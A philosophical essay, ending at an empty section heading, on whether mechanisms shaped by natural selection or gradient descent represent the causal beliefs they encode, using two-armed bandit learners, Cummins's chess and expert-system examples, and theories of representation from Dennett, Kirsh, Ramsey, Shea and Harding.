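# Whether evolved and trained mechanisms represent the beliefs they encode

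## What does it mean to encode a belief without representing it?

Philosophers and cognitive scientists usually take a belief to be an inner state that stands for something about the world and helps determine what its owner does. But much successful behaviour depends on facts about the world without any obvious inner state of that kind. The human cornea focuses light only because air bends light less than the cornea does, which is why everything blurs under water. Nobody supposes that some part of the eye stands for the refractive index of air; the eye just has a shape that works if air bends light that way. It is harder to say whether an animal or a trained computer program can similarly have a belief about causes built into it, such as the belief that pressing a certain lever produces food, when no part of it stands for that belief.

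A *mechanism* is the part of an organism or network that produces a given behaviour. A mechanism *encodes* a belief if it is built so that it succeeds only when the belief is true. It *represents* a belief if it has an internal state that stands for the belief's content, and the rest of the system uses the state to stand for that content. Philosophers disagree about what "stands for" requires. A *built-in assumption* is a belief that a mechanism encodes but no part of the mechanism represents. A *causal belief* is a belief about what causes what.

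The mechanisms at issue come from an *optimisation process*, which changes a system step by step toward better results on some measure. Natural selection is the oldest example. Individuals differ in traits that their offspring inherit, and the traits that help them leave more offspring become more common. Gradient descent is the standard way of training neural networks, which are programs that turn inputs into outputs through long chains of arithmetic. A network's *weights* are the numbers that training sets, and they normally stay fixed while the network runs. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes afresh for each input. For each weight, training works out whether a small increase would improve or worsen the results, moves the weight slightly in the better direction, and repeats this many times. An agent's *policy* is the resulting rule that maps its situation (and its goal, if it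 has one) to an action.

Selection works on a population, while gradient descent usually works on a single network, and this difference may matter. But they are alike in an important way, since neither requires the system to contain a record of why a change helped.

### Two learners and two levers

Suppose a box has two levers. Pressing the left one delivers food with probability 0.8, and pressing the right one delivers it with probability 0.3. Researchers call this a two-armed bandit, after the slot machine. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) uses data from 64 sessions of a physical version, in which nine mice chose between two water spouts. Only one spout gave water at a time, and the mice had to adapt whenever the working spout switched.

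Learner A has a single weight, w. It presses left with probability s(w) = 1/(1 + e^−w), the logistic function, which is one half at w = 0 and approaches 1 as w grows. Its expected reward per press is

0.8 s(w) + 0.3 (1 − s(w)) = 0.3 + 0.5 s(w).

The slope of this with respect to w is 0.5 s(w)(1 − s(w)), which is positive for every w and equals 0.125 at w = 0. Training therefore increases w until A nearly always presses left.

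A detects only whether a press brings food, not the slope, but a simple rule gets the same result on average. When a left press brings food, w rises by a small step size times (1 − s(w)). When a right press brings food, w falls by the step size times s(w). A press that brings no food leaves w unchanged. At w = 0, 40% of presses are left presses that bring food, each raising w by half a step, and 15% are right presses that bring food, each lowering w by half a step. The average change is therefore 0.2 − 0.075 = 0.125 steps upward.

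Learner B keeps a running average for each lever. After each press, it moves only that lever's average a tenth of the way toward the result, counting food as 1 and nothing as 0. It mostly presses the lever with the higher average but occasionally tries the other. After long practice, its averages hover around 0.8 and 0.3.

At this point the two learners are hard to tell apart by their behavior, because both press left almost every time. If the payoffs are then swapped, to 0.3 for left and 0.8 for right, A will keep pressing left until someone retrains it, because nothing that happens in the box changes w any more. Even then, A changes slowly at first. If it was pressing left 99% of the time, the slope is about −0.005, some 25 times shallower than at w = 0.

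B recovers by itself as long as it keeps trying both levers. After t trials of each, its expected average is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9^t for the left lever and 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.9^t for the right. These are equal when 0.9^t = 0.5, at t ≈ 6.6, so the right lever is ahead after about seven trials of each. If B presses the right lever on only every tenth trial, the expected averages cross after about twenty presses, mostly because eighteen presses of the left lever have lowered its average to 0.375. If B never presses the right lever, it cannot detect that the lever has improved.

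### What the weight encodes, and whether it represents it

A encodes only that the left lever has the higher payoff. It doesn't encode the payoffs themselves, 0.8 and 0.3, because payoffs of 0.51 and 0.50 would lead to the same final policy. For any payoffs p and q with p > q, the slope is (p − q) s(w)(1 − s(w)), which is still positive everywhere. *Small steps no more* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2025) proves the corresponding result for learning from individual payoffs. When two arms have different average payoffs, a close relative of A's rule ends up choosing the better arm with probability approaching 1, for any constant step size.

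Training always stops at some point, and the size of w then carries more information, because w climbs faster when the gap between the levers is wide. But for small steps, w depends on the gap multiplied by the length of training, so a gap of 0.5 over a thousand steps leaves w about where a gap of 0.05 over ten thousand steps would. Nobody could recover the gap from w without also knowing how training went.

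"Left pays better" is still a causal belief, though a thin one. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (Torresan and Baltieri, 2024) discusses a similar agent, which has learned to associate pressing a button with food. The paper places this agent at the implicit end of a scale, where action and outcome are fused. An agent at the explicit end represents the button as working a dispenser that can jam, so it can also get food by clearing the obstruction, whereas A can do nothing comparable.

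There is a decent case that w itself *represents* that left pays better. The sign of w depends on which lever paid better in training, the rest of A uses w to choose, and anyone who knows how A came about can read the fact off the number. But w looks at least as much like an instruction to press left. University courses on reinforcement learning teach roughly this distinction. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh introduce gradient methods with the question of whether a learner can select actions without estimating what they pay, and slides from McGill University describe such methods as storing preferences among actions instead of estimates of their value. In B, one could change the estimate for a lever and the rule that turns estimates into presses separately. A has only one number, so any change that altered what A "thinks" of the levers would also alter what it is disposed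 to do.

This consideration doesn't settle the question. A state might be both a description and an instruction, and a system as small as A may be a bad place to look for the difference between the two.

Like A, B has built-in assumptions. Each time B presses a lever, that lever's earlier results count for a tenth less in its average, so the average depends mainly on the last ten or so presses. This works only if the payoffs stay the same for longer than that. If they swapped every three presses, B's averages would always be out of date. No part of B stands for "payoffs last a while", and if B holds that belief anywhere, it is in the step size.

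Selection can build such assumptions into animals. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of unlearned knowledge in animals, describes experiments in which the biologists Dunlap and Stephens paired a nasty taste with either a colour or an odour over dozens of generations of fruit flies. The reliability of each pairing shaped what the flies' descendants readily learned.

Having numbers that change as a system learns is also not enough to settle whether the system represents what it has learned. *The Evolution of Learning Algorithms for Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes an evolved network with two changeable weights that learns simple functions of a single yes-or-no input. The two weights help shape the stable patterns into which the whole network settles. The learned function belongs to the whole network and cannot be found in either weight, though one might guess that one weight holds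 the answer for "yes" and the other the answer for "no".

### History, structure and running state

One might look for a belief in the history that shaped a mechanism, in the mechanism's fixed structure, or in the states it passes through while it works. People arguing about what an animal or a network "knows" often switch between these without saying so.

A's w is high because A pressed the left lever many times and it yielded 0.8, but that history is not inside A. A copy of A trained on levers yielding 0.51 and 0.50 could finish with the same w, and so could a copy whose programmer typed the number in by hand. All three would behave identically from then on. Philosophers disagree about whether w would also mean the same thing in all three, since some hold that a state gets its content from its past.

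The structure is what the history leaves behind, which is the weights in a network and the inherited anatomy and wiring in an animal. *Are Drosophila preferences for yeasts stable or contextual?* reports an experiment that put lines of genetically uniform fruit flies under selection for six months. Lines selected for attraction to a yeast their ancestors had liked less became attracted to it, while control lines kept their old preferences. This is natural selection's counterpart of training A, and as with A, the change is in what each fly starts out with.

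Running state is whatever changes as the mechanism runs, such as B's two averages or a network's activations. Individual flies also have running state. In *Basic reversal-learning capacity in flies suggests rudiments of complex cognition*, flies took about ten minutes to develop a marked preference for food whose odour was not paired with a bitter taste. When the experimenters reversed the pairing, the flies switched their preference faster than they had first formed it. B could not do that because its step size is fixed, so the flies' running state presumably includes more than two averages.

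A network's structure and its running state can hold different information. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network, one whose activations carry over from each step to the next, on 20,000 two-armed bandits with different payoffs. They then froze the weights. The network could still find the better arm of new bandits, and lost less reward than two standard algorithms designed for the task. When they removed the input that carried the last reward, performance fell to chance. The network's information about the current bandit must therefore have been in its activations, while its weights held a method for acquiring that information.

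Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, found that the same kind of training can also produce something much more like A. One arm of their two-armed bandit always paid zero, and the other had an average payoff that changed between episodes and was usually negative. In some conditions, the trained networks tried the uncertain arm for a while before choosing, and their activations settled into one of two patterns depending on which arm was better. When the uncertain arm was rarely worth trying, or too noisy to judge in the time available, the networks always took the safe arm "regardless of whether it is the better choice", and their activations settled into a single pattern.

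Lange and Sprekeler trained a thousand networks near the boundary between those conditions. The networks differed only in their random starting points, but both kinds emerged. So an observer who knows a network's design and training task still can't tell where to look for what it learned.

Large language models have the same division. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) describes what a model reads in its context as held in a state that the frozen model recomputes on every pass, whereas fine-tuning (further training on new material) writes such information into the weights. The same fact can be stored in either place. However, a model with room for a running record does not always use it well. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments, on a bandit task whose payoffs were reversed at trial 50. The reversal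 had only a weak effect on average, and in some runs Centaur kept choosing the arm that had been better before the reversal.

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5, all since superseded, on a two-armed bandit whose arms paid 0.75 and 0.25. Under most settings the models settled on the better arm and hardly ever rechecked the other. Fitting B's updating rule to these choices gave learning rates between 0.17 and 0.33, higher than B's, and almost deterministic choice. The study did not swap the payoffs, but a learner that hardly ever rechecks an arm would be slow to notice that it had improved.

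### Prediction and reading

The location of a belief matters most when conditions change. As long as the left lever is the better choice, an observer can credit A and B with the same belief and predict both correctly. For some purposes that is enough. In a model by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, of how training selects for patterns of behaviour, ascribing motivations to an AI is only a way of predicting its decisions, with no claim that it contains belief-shaped mechanisms. But in the two-lever case, such a description fits A and B equally well only until the swap, and fails for A immediately afterwards. The LessWrong essay *Optimisation* argues more generally that behaviour selected for its results tends to carry over to new conditions worse than behaviour guided by predictions of results, and that people who mistake the first kind for the second expect too much of it. The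 essay's contrast is a matter of degree, so it already allows for B's own limit, which is that B can cope with a swap but not with rapid swapping.

Where a network encodes a belief also determines what a researcher must examine to read it. A common tool is the *probe*, a small model trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. Training a probe requires cases in which the quantity varies, as B's averages do whenever the payoffs change. In A, w is the same on every trial, so a probe can't be trained to read it. A researcher who found no trace of "left pays better" in A's changing states would therefore be wrong to conclude that A did not depend on it. The researcher could instead train many copies of A on different levers and compare them, or read the weights directly.

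It is sometimes possible to tell what a network has learned by reading its weights. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic's language model Claude tried to identify which Atari video game each of several small networks had been trained on. Claude was given only the network's weights and a description of its inputs and outputs. It named Pong and Freeway in five attempts out of five and Breakout in four out of five, but failed every time on a fourth game. Its correct answers relied on both which bytes of the console's memory had unusually large weights and which actions the output layer distinguished. The test used only one trained network per game, and Breakout was also Claude's most common answer overall. Claude also needed to know what those bytes mean in each game. That an informed outsider can identify Pong from the weights does not show that the network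 itself has any state that stands for facts about Pong.

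## In what ways can information be in a system without being represented?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The designer added that opponents could usually take advantage by chasing the queen about. The remark was a good prediction of how the program played. But Dennett noted that the program had explicit representations at many levels, and none of them meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

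In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) asked how a chess program could contain the information that it should bring its queen out early without representing it. He counts false information as information, which this example requires because bringing the queen out early is usually a disadvantage.

Cummins first rules out an uninteresting explanation. A program might contain the rule "in circumstance C, make it a goal to bring out the piece with the highest current rating". If C often arises in the opening, when the queen has the highest rating, the running system will construct the goal "bring out the queen", even though the programmer never wrote that goal. The system then represents the goal while it runs, though not in its program text. Cummins therefore assumes that the system never represents the goal, even while running, and looks for other ways it could come to bring out its queen.

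### The order of the steps

A program for finding faults in circuits might check the capacitors only after verifying that the power supply works. Once it reaches the instruction to check the capacitors, the power supply must be fine, even if the program kept no record of that result. Programmers constantly rely on this kind of information, which Cummins calls *control-implicit* because it lies in the flow of control, the order in which a program carries out its instructions.

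Reading the capacitor instruction alone doesn't reveal this information. If someone moved the instruction to the front of the program, its wording would stay the same, but reaching it would no longer show anything about the power supply.

The chess program might bring its queen out early in this way. Suppose it considers its pieces in order, from the lowest rated to the highest, and moves on to a higher piece only if it finds no acceptable move with a lower one. The programmer chose this order to keep the queen back, but the part that scores moves was written mainly for the middle and end of the game, and it gives high scores to aggressive moves. Say a move needs 50 points to be acceptable. In the opening, the best move with any lesser piece might score 40 and a queen move that threatens something might score 55, so the program rejects the other moves and brings out the queen. In the middle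 game, a knight move might score 60, so the program never gets as far as considering the queen.

Cummins admits that this would be a very bad way to build a chess program, but he can still identify the false information it contains. Passing control to the queen amounts to assuming that the other moves are not aggressive enough, and the program does so much too early in the game. Lowering the pass mark from 50 to 35 would fix this, and a programmer could make that change without thinking about the queen.

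### The surroundings

Cummins's second example is a set of directions to his house. A visitor who starts from the right place and follows "two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon" will reach his door, so in a sense the directions contain his address. But nobody could work out the address from the directions and the starting point alone, because it depends as much on the streets as on the directions. A reader given one set of directions to Cummins's house and another to his friend Paul's would have to follow both routes, or trace them on a map, even to tell whether the two men live in the same place. Cummins calls such information *domain-implicit*.

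The directions are less reliable because they depend on the parked car. They work if the visitor sets out after seven, when most people have parked in front of their houses. At another hour they might lead the visitor to the bus depot.

The chess version has no instruction about the queen and no odd order of search. The program's tactics for seizing the centre of the board early on are not very good. Strong opponents know how to frustrate them and tend to do so in similar ways, which lead to positions where only the queen can protect the program's knights, so the program brings it out. Cummins thinks the designer's remark would be misleading about this program, because neither the programmer nor the program has any view about early queens. If anyone has the goal of drawing the queen out, it's the opponent. But he still thinks the flaw is in the program, just as the location of his house is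 in the directions.

The comparison is less exact than he suggests. The directions succeed only if he lives where they lead, so they encode a belief about where he lives. The tactics encode roughly the assumption that opponents will not break up an early grab for the centre. They don't depend on early queen moves being a good idea, since the queen comes out because the tactics have already failed. An observer who inferred the program's assumption from its most striking habit, bringing the queen out early, would therefore be wrong.

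### Rules that a system executes

Cummins's third kind of information concerns an imaginary program called FIXIT, which diagnoses faulty appliances. FIXIT is an expert system, a program meant to match a human expert at some task, and such programs consist of rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that". One of FIXIT's rules is:

(R) If the appliance doesn't start, find out whether it is plugged in.

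Most people who aren't experts start instead with a belief:

(B) If the appliance isn't plugged in, it won't start.

The novice works out from B and the wish to start the appliance that it would be sensible to look at the plug, while the expert just looks. The expert is therefore faster, and the two will make different sorts of mistakes.

B is a causal belief, and R is useful only because something like B is true. But R and B are not interchangeable. Someone who believes B can also work out that unplugging a circular saw will prevent anyone from starting it while its blade is off. R doesn't help with that, because it covers only appliances that someone is trying to start.

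There are also two ways for a system to have R. R might be an item in memory that other parts of the system look up. In that case, Cummins is willing to say that the system knows what to do, although it does not know what the novice knows. Or R might be an instruction in the program, which the system carries out without looking it up. He thinks these are quite different, and that writers on expert systems had mostly ignored the difference.

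Cummins argues in three steps that the chess program would not believe it should deploy its queen early even if it were given the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". This looks like the best case for the designer's remark, since the programmer has written the advice down.

1. For a system to believe something, a representation of it must exist in the system, be available as a premise in reasoning, and be open to revision in the light of evidence.
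2. The system carries out its instructions but does not represent them, so it can neither reason from them nor test them.
3. Executing an instruction is therefore not believing it.

A rubber band, he points out, "executes" the rule "if pulled, stretch", but nobody credits it with knowing how. The chess program does represent some things, such as where the pieces are and that the game is at an early stage. It updates these representations after every move and uses them to choose its moves. It doesn't use the advice about the queen in this way, though the programmer believed that advice and the program behaves accordingly.

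One could object that the instruction is represented in a file on the computer's disk. Cummins answers that the file is a representation for the interpreter, the separate software that reads the program and makes the machine carry it out. An engineer could instead build the chess program directly into circuits, and it would play the same way without any file.

The weak point of the argument is its first step. Someone who thinks that believing something is just being disposed to act in certain ways will not accept it, and Dennett's own theory of belief leans that way. The standard is also hard to apply to simple systems. A chess program's picture of the board serves as a premise only for choosing moves, and Cummins himself says only that it plays "something like" the role of belief, and that it is also open to evidence if the program can learn. But even if "belief" is the wrong word, the difference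 he points to is real, because the program can register that a bishop has moved but has no way to register that its queen keeps getting into trouble.

We should also expect any system that follows rules to follow some rules that it doesn't represent. Steiner (2005) points out in *Mental Explicitness* that even Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of the idea that thinking works on sentence-like symbols in the head, accepted that some rules must be hardwired. If a system had to consult a stored rule before doing anything, it would have to consult a second rule before applying the first, a third before applying the second, and so on, so it would never act.

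All of these chess programs would bring the queen out early against a strong opponent, but different changes would stop them. The program with the bad tactics may not do it against a weak opponent who doesn't resist in the centre. The program that considers its pieces in order would stop if its pass mark were lowered. The program with the explicit instruction will keep bringing its queen out, regardless of the scoring or the opponent, until a programmer deletes that instruction.

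### Dennett's three styles and Kirsh's measure

In *Styles of Mental Representation* (1983), Dennett distinguishes three styles of representation. A system represents information *explicitly* if it contains, in the right place, a physical structure that has a meaning and a mechanism for reading it. It represents information *implicitly* if the information follows logically from what it represents explicitly. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "all donkeys have ears", and so implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears. Dennett's example of the third style, *tacit* representation, is a pocket calculator. The calculator explicitly represents the question 2 + 2, the answer 4 and some intermediate results. But it does not look up a rule of arithmetic to get the answer, because its makers designed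 the circuits so that their output agrees with arithmetic. If the calculator instead found "2 + 2" in a stored table of sums, Spitzer notes, the entries in the table would be explicit representations.

Tacit representations can also come and go. Dennett describes an automatic lift that switches between one routine for working days and another for nights and weekends. While it runs the weekend routine, the lift tacitly represents that it is the weekend. The lift closely resembles the fault finder, whose stage in the program shows that the power supply works.

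Cummins and Dennett use "implicit" differently. For Dennett, information is implicit only if it follows logically from something the system has stored. What Cummins calls control-implicit and domain-implicit information doesn't, so if it belongs anywhere in Dennett's scheme it is tacit, as are executed rules. Chandler (2000) complains in *On Being Inexplicit* that Dennett gives many different-looking examples of tacit representation without a systematic account of what they share, and Dennett himself conceded that he had defined the term only impressionistically.

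Dennett's implicit style has a different problem: anyone who had learned a few axioms would count as implicitly representing everything that follows from them, including theorems that would take centuries to prove. David Kirsh's *When Is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990) in effect takes into account the work needed to get the information out. "The cube root of 125" and "5" refer to the same number, but a reader of the first has to calculate to get 5. Steiner quotes Kirsh as saying that explicitness "really concerns how quickly information can be accessed" or otherwise put to use.

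Kirsh developed his account of explicit information by asking what makes words on a page seem so explicit. Words have a definite place and a determinate meaning, they keep that meaning when moved, and anyone who knows the language can get at it directly. He doubted that these features carry over to representations in a brain or a machine, so he replaced them with conditions on use. The system must be able to separate symbols easily, identify each without effort, and read it in constant time, meaning that the number of steps does not grow with the size of the problem. The longer information takes to extract, the less explicit it is. Explicitness also depends on the reader. To someone who has memorised the cube roots, "the cube root of 125" is nearly as explicit as "5".

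Andy Clark and Hugh Clapin went further and dropped the requirement that the information have a place of its own. In their view, information is explicit if the system can use it easily and in a variety of ways, even if it is spread across all the connections of a neural network. Steiner objects that this confuses being accessible with being accessed. A person who isn't thinking about Paris can easily recall that it is in France, but nothing in their head need be expressing that thought at the moment. He also thinks the view goes wrong about specialised systems, such as the early stages of vision, whose states are plainly present and active even though the rest of the mind can't access them. He proposes that a system represents something explicitly at a given moment if a distinct structure whose function is to carry that content occurs in it at that moment. The structure can be scattered and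 can share parts with others, but it can't share all of its parts with another structure that is active at the same time. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (*Minds and Machines*, 1998) attempts a compromise that keeps a structural requirement but treats explicitness as a matter of degree.

The executed rule about the queen is still not an explicit representation. It takes effect very quickly, but Kirsh's measure concerns how quickly a system can read information, and no part of the chess program reads the rule. His measure is more useful for information that a system holds in a form its other parts could eventually use.

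### Calculators, paper aeroplanes and planets

Calling any of this "tacit representation" may be a mistake. A computer's arithmetic unit is the circuit that adds and compares numbers. Its outputs conform to the laws of arithmetic because engineers designed it that way. But a paper aeroplane conforms to the laws of aerodynamics, and nobody thinks it contains representations of those laws. If the arithmetic unit is no different, it contains no representation of arithmetic either. A defender of tacit representation might reply that the unit has procedural knowledge, the kind that computer scientists attribute to a program because of its rules, but then "tacit representation" is just a new name for a familiar idea.

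The reply fits some of the cases. A calculator might run a small program with a separate line for carrying the one, which a programmer could find and delete. That line is a rule the calculator executes, so "procedural" is a fair word for it, although Cummins would not call it knowledge. But the reply doesn't fit the chess program that considers its pieces in order. No line in that program has the content "bring the queen out early"; its pass mark and order of search together produce that behavior. So at least some tacit information is not procedural knowledge in the programmer's sense.

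The charge that it isn't representation at all is harder to answer. Spitzer tries to answer it with two tests from the philosopher Fred Dretske. A state represents something only if it carries information about it and has the function of carrying that information. Smoke carries information about fire but doesn't have the function of doing so. Spitzer argues that the calculator's circuits pass both tests, since they contain information about how to do arithmetic and their makers gave them that function.

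Neither half of Spitzer's defence is convincing. For Dretske, a state carries information about a property if the presence of the property reliably causes the state. The truths of arithmetic are never absent, so no circuit can vary with them, and Spitzer has to rely on an everyday sense of "information" that includes know-how. The calculator's circuits have the function of adding, but it doesn't follow that they have the function of carrying information about adding, any more than the fold in a paper wing has the function of carrying information about air. Her defence works better for learner A from the two-lever example, whose one weight ends up high or low depending on which lever gave more reward in training.

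Chandler uses function differently, to define tacit belief. An organism tacitly believes that a circumstance obtains if one of its traits needs that circumstance to perform its function, and no other part has the function of switching the trait on only when the circumstance obtains. This is close to a built-in assumption. The definition also solves an old problem, that planets obey Kepler's laws but surely don't believe them. A planet's motion has no function, so it can't depend on an assumption in this way. However, if folding a paper aeroplane to fly gives it a function, then it tacitly believes that there is air around it. The account therefore groups the aeroplane with the calculator rather than the planet. That is a sensible distinction for someone who wants to know what a mechanism relies on, but it isn't a reason to say that the mechanism represents what it relies on.

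Chandler also applies his account to the chess program, and concludes that it has a tacit *desire* to get its queen out, because its designer built it to do so. But in Cummins's version the designer wanted the opposite and the early queen is a side effect, so by Chandler's own standard that program has no such desire.

Causal beliefs are harder for Chandler to account for, as he acknowledges in a note. Dretske's example is a rat that learns to press a lever when a red light flashes. The rat has an internal state for the light and another for its hunger, but none for the belief that pressing the lever when the light flashes brings food. Dretske treats this belief as tacit. On Chandler's account, what the rat tacitly believes would have to be a condition that the pressing needs to work, but it sounds empty to say that pressing the lever brings food only if pressing the lever brings food. He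 therefore adds a separate clause, under which an organism also tacitly believes that its behaviour will do what it is for. Another solution is to name a more specific condition, such as the lever being connected to the feeder. That condition isn't empty, because an experimenter can disconnect the lever, and the rat's habit would then fail.

### The same kinds in a neural network

Executed rules are the easiest to find, because a network's weights mostly work like instructions. Suppose a tiny network predicts the voltage across a resistor by multiplying the current through it by a single weight. By Ohm's law, the voltage is the current times the resistance, so if every resistor in training has a resistance of 2 ohms, the network will learn a weight of 2. Given a current of 4 amps, it correctly outputs 8 volts. With a 3-ohm resistor, the right answer is 12 volts, but the network will still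 output 8, because its weight encodes the 2-ohm resistance from training.

A larger network might take the resistance as a second input and multiply the two inputs. This network has an activation that stands for the resistance, and it outputs 12. It executes Ohm's law but still doesn't represent it. Chandler discusses a real network of this kind, which Paul Smolensky described in 1988. Its answers about circuits follow Ohm's law, although it contains no symbolic statement of the law. Chandler adds that a network trained on a limited number of examples may only approximate the law, so the rule it executes can differ from the one its makers intended.

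Training revises a network's weights in light of evidence, which makes them unlike the chess program's instruction in one respect. But a separate training procedure usually does the revising, much as a separate interpreter reads the chess program's file. The network itself just multiplies by its weights and cannot check them.

A system can have control-implicit information only if it does different things in different cases. A plain network carries out the same operations in the same order on every input, so the order carries no information about any particular input. But some large networks contain several sub-networks and a router, a small component that selects which of them to run. Suppose that a router receives a whole sentence and sends each word to a French or an English sub-network, which receives only the word. The French sub-network can turn "chat" straight into the meaning "cat"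 without testing whether the word is French, because the router has already sorted the words by language. If a researcher overrides the router and sends the French sub-network "chat" from an English sentence about gossip, it will still produce "cat". A probe could read the language from the router's activations but not from the French sub-network's, which would be identical for the French and English words.

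Learner A also illustrates domain-implicit information. If we cross the wires between its output and the levers, the same weight will make it press right where it used to press left. So the weight encodes "left pays better" only given how A is connected to the box, and nobody could discover that connection by examining the weight. Similarly, when Claude identified Atari games from networks' weights, it also relied on its knowledge of the console's memory.

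The distinction between what a network executes and what it represents may not match the distinction between its weights and its activations. A language model that has learned where Paris is stores that fact in its weights, but when asked a question that depends on the fact, it can often bring it into its activations and use it to work out an answer. Steiner would say that the fact becomes explicit only at that point, because the same weights also store many other things. Clark and Clapin would say that it was explicit all along, because the model could use it so readily. On either view, the fact is much more like an item in FIXIT's memory than like an instruction.

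So if training teaches a language model to recommend checking the plug, we can't tell from where that lesson is stored whether the model has acquired something like R or something like B. A better clue would be whether the same training also made the model more likely to suggest unplugging a saw before changing the blade.

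## What makes an internal state a representation, or a belief?

The needle of a car's fuel gauge moves with the level of petrol in the tank, and drivers stop to fill up because it does. If the float in the tank jams, the needle may show half full when the tank is empty. A driver who saw the needle near zero last night may also set off early this morning to allow for a stop, before looking at the gauge again. Between them, the needle and the driver's memory meet four conditions that philosophers have proposed for representing something:

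- The state varies with what it stands for. This excludes the shape of the cornea, which would stay the same if air bent light differently.
- The rest of the system uses the state because it varies in that way. A tree's rings are wider in wet years, but the tree makes no use of the record. Someone who uses a thermometer as a bookmark does use it, but not because it tracks the temperature.
- The state can be wrong. If caterpillars stunt a tree in a wet year, its narrow ring isn't a mistake about the rainfall, whereas the jammed gauge is wrong about the petrol.
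- The state can guide behaviour when its object is absent. This excludes whatever state narrows the pupil in bright light, because that state lasts only as long as the light does.

Not everyone accepts all four conditions. Learner A's weight w does surprisingly well on them. It drives every press, it is wrong once the payoffs swap, and it guides A's choice before the press, when there is no food to detect. But it stops varying when training ends. Learner B's two averages meet the same conditions and keep varying. Unlike the driver, neither learner can use its information away from the levers, so both fail on a stricter reading of the last condition.

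### Doing the work of a representation

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the philosopher William Ramsey argues that anyone who calls a state a representation must show that it does a job in the system that we can understand only by treating it as a representation. The current in a doorbell circuit varies with a visitor's pressing of the button, and it makes the bell ring. But it only relays the press to the bell, and calling it a representation of the visitor adds nothing to our understanding of the circuit.

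Ramsey thinks that much of what cognitive scientists call representation is like this. According to Sprevak's review of the book, Ramsey holds that they could call most of these states relays or dispositions instead and carry on much as before. One notion he criticizes is the *receptor*, a state that is said to represent something because it reliably responds to it, as some brain cells respond to edges. In *Tacit representation and its problems* (2009), a chapter of the book that appeared online later, Ramsey concludes that cognitive scientists should abandon the receptor notion.

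Ramsey does count some things as representations, including models and maps. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, describes the underlying idea that some states represent because they function as internal models of things at a distance. The parts of a map are related to one another roughly as the places are, so a traveller can use a map, unlike a relay, to plan a route that nobody has taken.

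By this standard, A's weight w is only a disposition to press left. B's averages have a better claim to be representations. Suppose we add a third lever that pays 0.6 and give B a third average set to 0.6. B will correctly go on preferring the left lever, which pays 0.8. If the original payoffs had been 0.51 and 0.50, B would correctly have switched to the new lever. A's weight could be the same in both cases, so A can't use it to decide how to treat the third lever. Still, a follower of Ramsey could insist that B's averages are only relays with a memory, because food raises a number and the number makes presses more likely.

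Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives a less demanding account. It starts from what he calls task functions, which are things that a system does robustly and that selection or learning has stabilised. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, summarises the part of the account that concerns correlation: a component represents a property if it carries information about the property and this information helps explain how the system performs a task function.

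B's averages fit this well, since their correlation with the payoffs explains how B keeps getting food when the payoffs change. The correlation that explains A's success arose during training. Afterwards A does the same thing whatever happens, which isn't a robust way of finding the better lever. So w counts as a representation only if its history can give it content.

### Three conditions for networks

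Harding wanted conditions that researchers could test on neural networks. In one of her invented examples, a language model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. To check that explanation, we need to know what it would be for a network to take a word for a verb. Harding offers three criteria, which she regards as building blocks for a theory rather than a complete definition. They apply to a pattern of activations across many inputs:

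- *Information.* The activations carry information about the property, so a probe can predict the property from them.
- *Use.* The network uses this information in its task. If a researcher removes the information and leaves the rest of the activation alone, the output gets worse.
- *Misrepresentation.* The activation can be wrong about a particular input. If a researcher corrects it in such a case, the output improves.

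A network might record whether a sentence contains a comma without any later part of the network using that record. The record would pass the first test and fail the second. In the resistor network that takes a resistance as an input, the activation for the resistance can be wrong about the resistor if someone typed in the wrong figure. But if the activation just copies the input, it can't be wrong about the typed figure, barring a hardware fault, so the third test excludes it as a representation of that figure.

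The requirement that an intervention leave the rest of the activation alone is demanding. Suppose a model has to choose between "waves" and "wave" in "The man with the children ___ at us". A researcher erases the information that "man" is singular, and the model no longer prefers "waves". This seems to show that the model was using that information, but it would show much less if the erasure also scrambled the model's analysis of which noun goes with which verb.

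We can apply the criteria to the two learners in a case where the payoffs swap now and then, so that each lever is the better one half the time. An observer guessing which lever is currently better lacks one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Reading B's averages supplies most of that bit if swaps are rare, but reading w supplies none of it, because w is the same whichever lever is better.

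B's averages pass the other tests too. If B tries the worse lever on every tenth press, it earns an average of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75 per press. If we set the two averages equal, B chooses at random and earns 0.55 on average on its next press. Just after a swap, when the averages are out of date, B earns only 0.35 per press. If we then exchange the two averages, B immediately earns 0.75 per press again.

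However, similar changes to w have similar effects. If A presses left 99% of the time, setting w to 0 cuts its earnings from about 0.795 per press to 0.55. Reversing the sign of w after a swap raises them from about 0.305 to 0.795. By Harding's definitions these results don't count, since w carries no information for A to use. But if a researcher trains many copies of A, half of them on boxes where the right lever pays better, the sign of w carries nearly the whole bit of information about which lever pays better, and w passes all three tests.

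So the verdict on w depends on whether the training procedure is part of the system that produces the state. If it is, w varies with the levers as B's averages do, but more slowly. For a learner whose weights are now frozen, there is good reason to leave the procedure out, because it won't correct w when the payoffs change.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's criteria are relative to a task. The same state might represent a property in one task and not in another, which makes claims about representation less general. The paper also drops her misrepresentation criterion. Harding wants representation to explain a system's successes and misrepresentation to explain its failures, but a state can be mostly inaccurate and still produce robust success. For example, a bird that treats every passing shadow as a hawk will usually be wrong, and may live longer as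 a result. This is a good objection to using error only to explain failure, but it doesn't show that a state could represent something without being able to be wrong about it, since the bird's state is wrong most of the time.

### Four standards for belief

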